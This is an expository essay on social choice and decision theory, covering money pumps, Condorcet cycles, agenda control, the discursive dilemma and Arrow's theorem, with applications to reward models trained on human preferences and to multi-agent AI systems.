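# When groups of coherent agents are not coherent: voting, utility sums, markets and systems of AI agents

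## Coherent preferences in one agent and in a group

Decision theorists call an agent coherent when its choices fit one consistent ranking of the possible outcomes. The agent can be anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm, a committee or a computer program. A group turns its members' many rankings into one pattern of behaviour by voting, adding up their interests, bargaining or trading. Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions, have known since the eighteenth century that this pattern can be inconsistent even when every member is consistent. How consistent it is depends on how the group combines its members' preferences. Engineers who build systems from many AI agents, each of which may be perfectly consistent on its own, now face the same question.

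### The axioms and the theorem

Preferences, in the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), are subjective comparative evaluations. An agent ranks X above Y by its own standards, whatever the true merits of X and Y, and the agent may be an individual or a collective. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. (The technical version uses the relation "at least as good as", so that transitivity covers indifference too.)

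Most choices carry risk, so the options in the theory are lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. A further condition, the independence axiom, requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers. Suppose a woman prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million. Now suppose that, whichever option she picks, she receives it only with probability two thirds and otherwise gets nothing. Her options have become a two-thirds chance of $1 million and a one-third chance of $3 million. Both options have changed in the same way, so under independence she must still prefer the chance of $1 million. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) introduces the axiom with this pair of choices, which is similar to but simpler than a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published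 in 1953. Many people who face Allais's puzzle violate the axiom by taking the safe option when it is certain and the bigger prize when both options are risky.

The last axiom, continuity, rules out treating any outcome as infinitely good or bad. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers a lottery between A and C over B when A is likely enough, and prefers B over the lottery when C is likely enough.

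John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s what follows from the four axioms together. If an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and obey independence and continuity, then there is a way to give every outcome o a number u(o), its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Write P(o) for the probability of outcome o under lottery X and Q(o) for its probability under lottery Y. Then

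X is at least as good as Y for the agent if and only if Σ P(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ Q(o)·u(o),

where each sum runs over all outcomes. The average is the lottery's expected utility. abramdemski, in *VNM Theorem*, glosses the result as choosing for the best average case.

The theorist constructs the utility function u to match the agent's preferences, and its values do not measure pleasure or welfare. Nor are those values unique, since doubling all of them or adding ten to each leaves every comparison as it was. This doesn't matter for one agent, but it becomes a problem when someone wants to add one member's utilities to another's.

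A coherent agent, then, is one whose preferences are complete and transitive and, under risk, fit an expected utility.

### Paying to go round in a circle

Philosophers often defend these axioms with a money pump, a series of trades, each accepted, that leaves the trader with what it had at the start minus a payment. Gustafsson retells the first example, from 1955. A university offers a candidate a full professorship with a salary of $5,000. The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate chooses the more prestigious post when the ranks are adjacent, so he prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But he prefers assistant to full because the assistant post pays $1,000 more. He pays the dean $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, another $20 to swap that for the associate one, and a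 third $20 to get the full professorship back. He preferred the new contract in every trade, but he now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer.

The obvious reply is that a candidate who foresaw all the swaps would stop after the first. He would pay $20 for the assistant contract, which he prefers to his original one. He would then turn down the associate post, because he would know that if he took it, he could not resist the last swap and would end up as a full professor with $60 less, which he likes less than the assistant post.

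Foresight does not protect the candidate if the dean rearranges the offers, as Gustafsson shows in *Money-Pump Arguments*. This time the dean begins by asking for $20 to go away. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer to exchange his full professorship for the associate post at no charge. If he refuses that too, the dean will offer the assistant post, also free. The candidate reasons backwards. He would accept the assistant post at the last offer, so the middle offer is a choice between associate and assistant, and he would choose associate. The first offer is therefore a choice between a full professorship minus $20 and an associate professorship, and he pays. He has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that he prefers the outcome of another available plan. If he had refused all three offers, he would have kept both the full professorship and the $20, but he pays because he expects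 that he would otherwise accept the associate post.

The woman who broke the independence axiom can be exploited in the same way. Suppose she holds the ticket that gives her an even chance of $3 million if the gate opens. A dealer tells her that if it opens, he will offer her a certain $1 million in place of the gamble, unless she pays him a dollar now. She knows she would accept the offer, since she prefers the certain million. Refusing to pay would therefore leave her with a two-thirds chance of $1 million, which she likes less than her present ticket minus a dollar. So she pays, and however the lottery comes out, she has a dollar less than if she had kept her dollar and declined the swap.

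These stories depend on some assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the exploiter must be able to combine the goods with money, and the agent must be willing to pay some further sum for each swap, however much it has already paid. The exploiter must also be right about what the agent's preferences apply to. In *a confusion about preference orderings*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one contributor considers an agent that is content to move from A to B to C and back forever. If the agent values the whole history, its preferences among histories may contain no cycle, and paying for each round is like paying for a carousel ride.

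That defence is sometimes right, but if every difference in circumstances made for a different outcome, no conduct would be inconsistent. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as distinct only where an agent may rationally care about the difference between them. This rule does not support the professor who says that "a full professorship I had to pay for" is a separate option, because Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about the history as such.

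### Indifference and preference gaps

Failures of completeness are harder to notice. Suppose someone has won a free trip to either Austin or Boston and cannot choose. She may find the trips equally good, or they may differ so much that she has no ranking of them. These two cases look alike from the outside, but adding a dollar to the Boston trip distinguishes them. If she was indifferent, she will now choose Boston, because Boston with a dollar is better than Boston alone, which was exactly as good as Austin. If she is still as torn as before, she has a preference gap, meaning that the two options are neither ranked nor equal, so slightly improving one does not settle the choice. Philosophers call the improvement a sweetening.

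Gustafsson argues that the distinction between indifference and a gap would be empty without such a test. If we relabelled a coherent agent's indifferences as gaps but left its responses to bonuses unchanged, it would behave as before and be no easier to exploit. Completeness matters in practice because gaps, unlike indifference, are insensitive to small bonuses and costs. The traveller might well call herself "indifferent" between Austin and Boston even though adding a dollar to either option would not make her prefer it, but by the sweetening test she has a gap.

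The test does not show why the ranking is missing. Some gaps close with more information or an hour's thought. For example, the dollar may not settle the choice for someone who just hasn't looked up the weather in Austin. Other gaps may never close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct.

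### From the members to the group

An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes the members' preferences or beliefs and returns those of the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines it formally as a function from a profile, which contains one vote for each member, to a collective decision. Examples include majority rule and dictatorship, under which the decision always matches the vote of one fixed member. Three people who vote on two options without abstaining can produce eight profiles. If a tie counts as a possible result, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, possible aggregation rules for those profiles.

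Most of these rules are absurd, and social choice theorists impose conditions to exclude them. The Pareto condition, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is among the mildest: if every member prefers A to B, so does the group. A rule that always picks the option most members reject violates it, because the rule would pick B when every member prefers A. The condition doesn't apply when members disagree.

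A group can easily have coherent preferences if one member dictates them. Whatever rankings the other members hold, the group's ranking is the dictator's, so it is just as coherent. It also meets the Pareto condition, because the dictator shares any preference that everyone holds. When more than one member's preferences count, the collective preferences "may or may not inherit" the properties of the individual ones, according to *Social Choice Theory* in the Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science.

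Even without lotteries, a group of coherent members can be incoherent because its preferences form cycles or have gaps, or because its choices depend on a hidden internal state.

A group has a cycle when it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as the candidate in the dean's office did. Majority voting is the classic source. The candidate's preferences formed a cycle because different considerations decided different comparisons, and an electorate's can do so because different majorities decide them. If the group acts on its preferences and can pay, an exploiter can use it as a money pump, charging it for a series of trades that returns it to where it started or, with the offers rearranged, charging it in advance for staying where it is.

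Even a group of two can have a preference gap when neither member has one. Suppose the traveller has a companion, and each of them now has a firm and complete ranking. He prefers Boston, she prefers Austin, and an extra dollar wouldn't change either preference. They have agreed to change an existing booking only if both consent, so they will keep whichever tickets they hold, even if the other trip comes with an extra dollar. By the sweetening test, the couple has a preference gap, and no amount of reflection will uncover a hidden ranking. The couple is a veto committee, a group that changes its state only if no member objects.

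Suppose a dealer tries to make money from a single traveller with a gap, who holds the Boston trip plus a dollar. The dealer offers her Austin for it, and then plain Boston for Austin. She has no preference against either swap, and if she makes both she has lost a dollar for nothing. But her preferences don't require her to make both, and if she stops at Austin, the dealer has only exchanged one trip for another. Gustafsson calls such a scheme non-forcing and thinks it an implausible way to exploit anyone. If the traveller always keeps what she has when she lacks a preference, the dealer gets nothing, and the couple with mutual vetoes does this automatically. It is disputed whether a cleverer sequence of offers, with further assumptions about prudent planning, proves gaps irrational.

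Preferences can look contradictory when they depend on a hidden state. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, and Boston to New York if he has just come from Philadelphia. An observer who records only the cities will see a contradiction. It disappears once the observer treats "New York, coming from Washington" and "New York, coming from Philadelphia" as separate options. Similarly, a group might choose differently between seemingly identical options because of a change in who holds the chair that month or, in a market, how wealth is spread among the traders.

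A money pump has to return the agent to its starting point in every respect that matters, except for the fee it has paid. If the agent has a hidden state, it may only appear to have returned. Wentworth therefore argues that we should look for cycles in preferences over full states, including hidden variables. A system with such a cycle throws resources away, but an outsider cannot pump a system without one, however erratic it looks. He also connects hidden states with gaps in preferences. The traveller cannot trade one version of New York for the other, so he has no preference between them and stays in whichever he is in.

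Splitting states is the same technique as redescribing the cycling agent's options as histories, and it can be abused in the same way. An analyst who is free to invent a new hidden variable for every puzzling choice can make any group look consistent. The explanation is credible when someone could check the variable independently, as with the traders' bank balances.

### Coherence is not alignment

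Coherence concerns the form of an agent's preferences, not what the agent wants. Steele and Stefánsson's *Decision Theory* describes its subject as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. Alignment does concern the content of preferences, since an aligned agent is an AI agent that pursues what the person or body it serves intends.

Neither coherence nor alignment guarantees the other. Suppose a hospital sets an AI agent to buy its surgical gloves, and the agent ranks every offer by price alone. Its preferences are complete and transitive, it handles risk by expected cost, and no dealer can use it as a money pump. But it will also buy gloves that tear. The hospital wanted safe operations at a reasonable price, and the agent's consistency makes it no safer. If anything, a consistent agent with the wrong aim is more worrying than an inconsistent one,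 because it does not waste resources on trades that lead back to where it started. Conversely, an AI agent that served the couple in the trips example and faithfully respected both of their vetoes would be aligned with them, but its preferences would be incomplete because it would take over their preference gap.

Incoherence need not hurt anyone either. The money-pump argument rests on the principle that rational preferences must hold up in every possible situation, however unlikely. Gustafsson says in *Money-Pump Arguments* that he does not aim to show that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. A reading club whose majority preferences cycle among three novels has collective preferences as irrational as the candidate's. It will read one of the three, probably whichever was put to the vote last, and the cycle will cost the members nothing unless someone who controls the order of the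 votes charges them to change books.

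## Majority voting and Condorcet cycles

Ruth, Sam and Tom run a small firm and must choose one of three offices, A, B and C. All three partners are coherent. From best to worst, Ruth ranks the offices A, B, C; Sam ranks them B, C, A; and Tom ranks them C, A, B. They vote on two offices at a time, and the majority decides.

| Vote | Ruth | Sam | Tom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A wins 2 to 1 |
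| B or C | B | B | C | B wins 2 to 1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C wins 2 to 1 |

The firm therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, described such cycles in 1785, and social choice theorists call them Condorcet cycles. The cycle arises because a different pair of partners forms the majority in each vote, even though no partner has made a mistake or changed their mind.

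A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head to head. None of the offices is a Condorcet winner, so whichever one the firm takes, there is another that two of the three partners prefer.

### A pump against the firm

Suppose the firm has a lease on A, and a broker controls the other two offices. He offers to swap A for C for a fee of $30, which the partners would share equally. Sam and Tom would each pay $10 to be in C, so they outvote Ruth. Next he offers to swap C for B at the same price, and Ruth and Sam outvote Tom. Finally he offers to swap B for A, again for $30, and Ruth and Tom outvote Sam. The firm is back in A and $90 poorer. Each partner voted for two of the three swaps but would rather have kept A and the money.

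Even if the partners look ahead, the broker can take their money by rearranging his offers, as the dean did with the candidate. The broker first asks for $30 to go away. If they refuse, he will offer them B for free and, if they turn that down, C. The partners can see that refusing would leave them with B, so Ruth and Tom vote to pay.

The firm could adopt a rule against returning to an office it has voted to leave. The broker's original series of swaps would then end at B, after two fees. But the order of the votes would decide where the firm ends up.

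### Setting the agenda

Now suppose there is no broker and no existing lease, and Ruth chairs the meeting. The partners will vote on two offices first, and the winner will face the third. Ruth wants A, and only C can beat it, so she opens with B against C. B wins, and A then beats B. As chair, Sam could get B by opening with A against C, and Tom could get C by opening with A against B. Each of them can win by leaving their favourite out of the first vote, because the one office that would beat it loses there.

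This assumes that the partners vote for the office they prefer in each round. If they look ahead, Ruth's plan fails. Sam can see that B would lose to A in the second round, while C would beat A. He ranks A last, so he votes for C over his favourite, B. Tom also votes for C, and C wins. If Ruth expects this, she can open with A against C instead. A would then beat B in the second round, while C would lose to B, so the first vote is effectively a choice between A and B, and the partners choose A. Whether or not the partners look ahead, the chair can get any of the three offices as long as she knows how the others will vote.

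In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) considered options that vary in several dimensions, such as a budget with one figure for roads and another for schools. In the standard version of this model, each voter has an ideal budget and prefers budgets closer to it. According to the summary of the result in the web article *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, if there is no equilibrium, meaning an option that no majority would leave, all options belong to the same cycle. Someone who controls the agenda can then lead the voters from any budget to any other through a series of majority votes.

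Equilibria are rare in two or more dimensions. When a budget has two figures, it is an equilibrium only if every straight line through it has at most half of the voters' ideal budgets on each side. For three voters, this means their ideal budgets must all lie on one line.

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to voters with almost any continuous preferences, provided no two of them have the same preferences locally. McKelvey added that agendas can reach virtually any point, even one that every voter likes less than some alternative. To see how a majority can do this, suppose the three partners have $99 to share, and each cares only about his or her own part.

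| Proposal | Ruth | Sam | Tom | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $33 | $33 | $33 | |
| First change | $49 | $50 | $0 | Ruth and Sam |
| Second change | $50 | $0 | $1 | Ruth and Tom |
| Third change | $0 | $1 | $2 | Sam and Tom |

After three votes, each of which made two partners better off, $96 has gone and all three are worse off than at the start.

McKelvey's theorem shows that such paths exist, but they are hard to use. The chair needs to know everyone's preferences in detail, may need a great many votes, and depends on voters who don't look ahead. Sam, for example, would be unlikely to vote for the first change if he foresaw the second. A majority is also much easier to steer towards the centre of the voters' ideal points than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre.

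### How often cycles occur

Theorists usually start with voters who pick their rankings at random. There are six possible rankings of three options, so three voters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. In six of these, the voters hold the partners' three rankings, one each. In another six, they hold the reverse of those rankings, which gives a cycle in the other direction. If all combinations are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or about 5.6%. It rises with more voters and levels off at about 8.8%.

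Adding options has a much larger effect. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, calculate this effect for the preferences that developers collect to train language models. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called labelers compare a model's responses to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

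If a majority prefers response 1 to response 2, response 2 to response 3, and response 3 to response 1, no set of scores can agree with all three majorities, because response 1 would need a higher score than itself. Liu and colleagues also prove the converse. If there are no ties and no cycles, the responses can be ranked so that each one beats all those below it, and any scores that decrease down the ranking will match the majorities. So when there are no ties, a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle.

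To see how quickly cycles become likely, take three labelers with random rankings and divide n responses into separate groups of three. Each group escapes a cycle with probability 17/18. No response belongs to two groups, so the groups are independent of one another, and the chance that all of them escape is

(17/18)^(n/3)

when n is a multiple of three. With 30 responses this is about 56%, so there is at least a 44% chance of a cycle. With 300 responses the chance is at least 99.7%. The true figures are higher, because the calculation ignores every cycle among responses from different groups. Thirty responses contain 4,060 possible groups of three, and the bound uses only ten of them.

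A group can have a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner, since one option may beat all the others while three weaker ones beat each other in a circle. But Condorcet winners also become rarer as the number of options, n, grows. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) established how fast their probability falls for any fixed odd number of voters with random rankings. For three voters, the chance that a winner exists shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of options roughly halves it.

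Cycles are rare in real elections. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) examined 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and found a Condorcet winner in all but two. One cycle occurred in a 2021 election for the Minneapolis City Council, in which voters preferred Yusra Arab to Cam Gordon, Gordon to Robin Wonsley, and Wonsley to Arab, all by narrow margins.

Condorcet winners are less common in other kinds of votes. Only about 74% of the 22,309 online polls that Todd and Volić examined had one. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), the share was 86% across all the data but only 37% for a collection of city rankings. In another 28% of the city rankings, some option lost to no other but tied with at least one, so the lack of a Condorcet winner does not always mean a cycle. Cycles were less common in polls with more votes. In a set of about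 10,000 non-political online polls, 17% of those with at least ten votes had a cycle, but only 1.2% of those with at least 300 did.

The gap between the theory and the elections comes mostly from the assumption of uniform randomness, under which each voter picks independently and is as likely to rank A above B as B above A. Such an electorate has no popular candidates, no hopeless ones and no parties. However many people vote, every head-to-head vote is nearly tied and chance decides the winner, so the figure levels off at 8.8% instead of falling to zero.

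Even a slight common leaning among voters changes this. If 52% of a population prefers A to B, a random sample of 10,001 voters will almost always have a majority for A. So the chance of a cycle approaches zero as the electorate grows, unless the population's own majorities are tied or form a cycle. In *Map of Elections* (2024), 55% of 480 computer-generated elections had a Condorcet winner, but only one of the elections with uniformly random rankings did.

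Liu and colleagues accept that uniform randomness is often unrealistic, and also prove a version of their result without it, in which each response has a weight. A labeler picks her favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then picks her second choice the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. If the weights stay within fixed limits, the chance of a cycle still approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

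The guarantee is much weaker than it sounds, though. If the largest weight is ten times the smallest, the formula for three labelers guarantees an even chance of a cycle only at around 450 million responses. The real chance is surely higher, since the bound is crude, but the theorem doesn't establish by how much. The fixed limits also exclude the case in which most of the added responses are hopeless, as they would be for an arithmetic problem with one right answer. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect cycles where labelers disagree about many comparable responses, such as answers to a question of taste or politics, but it doesn't measure how often cycles occur in real training data.

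When the labelers' majorities form a cycle, training still yields a reward model with coherent scores, but those scores conflict with at least one of the majorities, and nobody has deliberately chosen which. Liu and colleagues point to Nash learning from human feedback as an alternative, in which developers model the pairwise preferences directly and train the language model to produce responses that do well against any rival. The trained model always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise varies its answer. With rankings split evenly like those of Ruth, Sam and Tom, it would give each of the three responses a third of the time.

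### When the options lie on a line

In the 1940s, the Scottish economist Duncan Black found a common pattern of preferences that rules out cycles. Suppose a committee must set a budget. Each member has a favourite figure and, on either side of it, likes figures less the further they are from it. Black called such preferences single-peaked, because a graph of each member's preferences has one peak, at the favourite figure. Members can disagree by any amount about which figure is best.

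When the number of members is odd, the winner is the favourite figure of the median voter, the member in the middle when they are ordered by their favourites. Suppose her favourite is $30,000 and someone proposes $40,000. She and everyone with a lower favourite vote against the change, because $40,000 is further above their favourites than $30,000 is. Together they are a majority. Any other figure loses to $30,000 in the same way, so $30,000 is the Condorcet winner.

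The committee also gets a complete and transitive ranking. If $30,000 is removed from the list, the members' preferences over the remaining figures are still single-peaked, so there is again a winner, which takes second place. Repeating this ranks all the figures. With an even number of members, ties can occur, but, as *Map of Elections* notes, there is always at least one option that no other option beats.

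The three partners' preferences cannot be single-peaked, however we order the offices. Whichever office is in the middle is some partner's last choice, so that partner's preferences have two peaks, one at each end.

Single-peakedness fails in less contrived cases too. A parent who will pay for a private school unless the public one is excellent may want high spending on public schools most, low spending next, and moderate spending least. The pattern also requires a single dimension. If the committee has to set two figures at once, there may be no median voter for the whole budget, and McKelvey's cycles become possible again. Still, many electorates are roughly ordered from left to right, which helps explain why their majorities seldom form cycles.

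### Majorities that contradict themselves

Majority voting can also make a group's judgments about what is true inconsistent, even when each member's judgments are consistent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with a case from legal scholarship. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and he broke it (q).

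| | p: valid contract | q: breach | p and q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority holds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he is not liable. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A Condorcet cycle is the same kind of failure. A majority of the partners accepts each of the claims "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A", but the three cannot all be true if "better than" is transitive.

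A group can fall into the dilemma even if it votes on the issues at different times. In one of List and Pettit's examples, a political party resolves in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, each time by majority vote. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier resolutions may require an answer that most members reject.

List and Pettit proved that changing the size of the required majority does not help. Their theorem covers any group of two or more members whose questions include at least p, q, "p and q" and the denial of "p and q". No rule for forming the group's judgments satisfies all of these conditions:

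- *Universal domain.* The rule works for every combination of judgments that rational members might hold.
- *Anonymity.* It makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
- *Systematicity.* The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- *Collective rationality.* The group accepts either each proposition or its denial, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the propositions it has accepted.

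The proof is short for three members. Anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat any two propositions with equally many supporters alike. In the judges' case, p, q and the denial of "p and q" have two supporters each, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it must accept "p and q", because it has rejected the denial, but "p and q" implies p, which it has also rejected.

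A group that cannot satisfy all four conditions can give one up. It does not need universal domain if its members' views have a structure similar to single-peaked preferences, which List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls unidimensional alignment. Views have this structure if the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle person on every proposition, so its judgments are as consistent as that person's. The judges cannot form such a line because each of them is alone on one of the three questions and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

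A court cannot count on its judges to line up. It can, however, give up systematicity by having the judges vote only on the premises, p and q, and deriving its verdict from the results. In the example, it finds the defendant liable. The court's judgments are then consistent whatever the judges think, and each judge still has an equal say, but the court may reach a verdict that most of its members reject.

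Voting on premises can even lead a group to a decision that every member opposes. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so each premise has a majority of two to one, but all three workers oppose the purchase. If they vote only on the premises, the company buys the device.

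Voting on premises also requires the members to agree on which propositions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that people differ about this, since one person may be surer of the conclusion than of the claims meant to support it. In the judges' case, voting on p and q makes the defendant liable, while voting on p and on liability clears him and commits the court to saying that he did not break the contract. Whoever chooses the questions can therefore decide the verdict, much as Ruth could choose the office by ordering the votes.

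## Arrow's theorem and the rules that survive it

Majority voting does not turn the rankings of Ruth, Sam and Tom into a consistent ranking for the firm. From Condorcet's time onwards, people looked for a better method by proposing rules and studying their faults. The American economist Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, instead wrote down a few conditions that a reasonable rule ought to meet and asked which rules meet them. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he concluded that no rule meets them all when there are three or more options.

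### Five conditions

Arrow's rules take one ranking from each member, with ties allowed, and return a preference for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule works whatever the members' rankings are. If ties count, there are 13 ways to rank three offices, so a rule for the three partners needs an answer for all 13³, or 2,197, combinations.
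- *Social ordering.* The group's preference is always complete and transitive. Majority voting fails here, because it can send the partners round in a circle.
- *The Pareto condition.* If every member prefers A to B, so does the group. A rule that ranks the offices by rent alone fails, because all three partners might prefer a dearer one.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The group's preference between A and B depends only on how each member ranks A against B. If Sam goes off C but still prefers B to A, the firm's preference between A and B cannot change.
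- *Nondictatorship.* There is no member whose every strict preference is automatically the group's. "The firm wants whatever Ruth wants" fails.

With two options, majority voting meets all five conditions. Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five when there are three or more options and a finite number of members.

Under the last condition, someone who only follows others can count as a dictator. The encyclopedia gives the example of a committee of three on which one member, Zelig, always adopts the opinions of whoever sits nearest. Zelig is on the winning side of every majority vote, so he is a dictator in Arrow's sense. This depends on restricting the rankings that can occur, because under unrestricted domain a dictator also gets his way when everyone else disagrees with him.

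### Why only a dictator is left

A coalition of members is decisive for A over B if the group prefers A to B whenever everyone in the coalition does, whatever the others prefer. The Pareto condition makes the whole membership decisive for every pair. The proof assumes the first four conditions and shrinks this coalition until one person is left.

The first step shows that a coalition with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose we know only that the group prefers A to B when everyone in the coalition does and everyone outside it prefers B to A. Now suppose the coalition's members all rank A above B and B above C, while everyone else puts B on top and ranks A and C however they like. The group prefers A to B by assumption and B to C because everyone does, so by transitivity it prefers A to C. By independence, that preference can depend only on how individuals rank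 A and C. Since the outsiders could rank those two either way, the group prefers A to C whenever the whole coalition does, which makes the coalition decisive for A over C.

We can replace the first option in the same way. If the coalition ranks the options C, A, B and everyone else puts A last, the group prefers C to A and A to B, so it prefers C to B. By replacing one option at a time, we can get from any pair to any other. For instance, we can get from "A over B" to "B over A" by going through "A over C" and then "B over C". A coalition that wins one pair when everyone else opposes it is therefore decisive for every pair.

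The second step shows that any decisive coalition with at least two members contains a smaller decisive coalition. We split the coalition into two parts. Suppose the first part has Ruth's ranking (A, B, C), the second has Sam's (B, C, A), and everyone outside the coalition has Tom's (C, A, B). Both parts prefer B to C, so the group does too. The rest of the argument depends on how the group ranks A and B.

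If the group prefers B to A, then it does so when only the second part prefers B to A, and by the first step the second part is decisive on its own. If the group doesn't prefer B to A, then A is at least as good as B for the group. Since B is better than C for the group, A must be better than C. Only the first part prefers A to C, so the first part is decisive on its own.

In both cases a smaller coalition is decisive. We can split that coalition in the same way and repeat until only one member remains, who is a dictator.

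The rankings in the second step are the ones in Condorcet's cycle, so the partners' difficulty was not specific to majority voting. The step also uses both halves of the social-ordering condition. By completeness, the group either prefers B to A or finds A at least as good as B. In the second case, full transitivity lets us conclude that the group finds A better than C. If we weaken either requirement, the coalition can stop shrinking before it has only one member.

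### Counting the other options

If the firm drops the independence condition, it can use the Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. Each member's last choice gets one point, the next one up gets two, and so on, and the group ranks the options by their totals. Totals are numbers, so the ranking is always complete and transitive. With Ruth, Sam and Tom's rankings, each of the three offices gets six points, so the firm is indifferent among them.

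The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how the count violates independence in an election with four candidates.

| | Voter 1 | Voters 2 and 3 | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ballots | A, B, C, D | B, A, C, D | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 | 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 |
| Second ballots | A, C, D, B | B, A, C, D | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 |

No voter has changed which of A and B they prefer, yet the group now prefers A. Voter 1 might move B to the bottom to get this result. When people raised such objections, Borda is said to have replied indignantly that his scheme was for honest people.

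Defenders of independence point to this kind of manipulation, but critics question whether the condition is worth keeping. Gerry Mackie says the word "irrelevant" is misleading. In the American presidential election of 2000, independence would prevent voters' opinions of Ralph Nader from affecting the public's ranking of Bush and Gore, even though Nader was on the ballot. It would also exclude their opinions of Abraham Lincoln, which seems right. The economist Marc Fleurbaey objects that independence rules out some judgments of fairness. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a basket of fruit. Ann envies Bob if she would prefer to swap baskets. A rule that satisfies independence cannot use that preference when comparing the present allocation with some other proposal, because the swap is a third option.

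The Borda count also has a practical weakness for a group that wants to be coherent. The firm must score all its options once and stick to the totals. If it rescores only the two offices the broker offers each time, the office ranked higher on each ballot gets two points and the other gets one. This is equivalent to majority voting, so the broker can collect his fees.

### Expecting fewer rankings

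If a group has an odd number of members and their rankings are always single-peaked, majority voting meets Arrow's other conditions, provided the same person isn't always in the middle. A group with an even number of members can add a "phantom voter", the encyclopedia's term for a fixed imaginary ballot that is single-peaked along the same line, and then use majority voting.

Arrow assumed unrestricted domain because people usually have to choose a rule before they know what the members will want. He did not think the condition was always appropriate. If the members are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of his own slice, there is no reason to demand a rule that could also handle people who want less pie.

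Discussion may also make members' preferences more orderly. The encyclopedia reports evidence that deliberation sometimes brings a group's rankings closer to single-peakedness. But a group that relies on this needs another rule for when deliberation doesn't have that effect.

Giving up the Pareto condition is much less useful. The firm could then adopt a ranking of offices from its founding documents and keep it whatever the partners think. This would be consistent, but it hardly counts as combining their preferences.

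### Oligarchies and vetoes

Suppose we keep every other condition but weaken social ordering, so that the group must still rank every pair and its strict preferences must still be transitive, but its indifference need not be. In 1969 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that the only rules this adds are what he called liberum veto oligarchies, after the right of each deputy in the old Polish parliament to block a decision. In an oligarchy, some set of members, the oligarchs (just one in a dictatorship), decide whenever they are unanimous, and each of them can prevent the group from preferring an option that he or she likes less.

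Each member of the smallest decisive coalition has a veto. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, gives a short proof. Suppose Ruth belongs to this coalition and prefers A to B. Let her rank C between the two, let the rest of the coalition put C last, and let everyone outside it put C first. The whole coalition prefers A to C, so the group does too. If the group also preferred B to A, it would prefer B to C. But only the coalition's other members prefer B to C, so they would be decisive without Ruth, and the coalition would not be the smallest. The group therefore cannot prefer B to A.

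Under Gibbard's conditions, the group has to be indifferent between two options when two oligarchs disagree about them. If the oligarchs are Ruth and Sam, the firm prefers B to C, because both of them do. But it treats A as exactly as good as B and exactly as good as C, because they disagree about those pairs.

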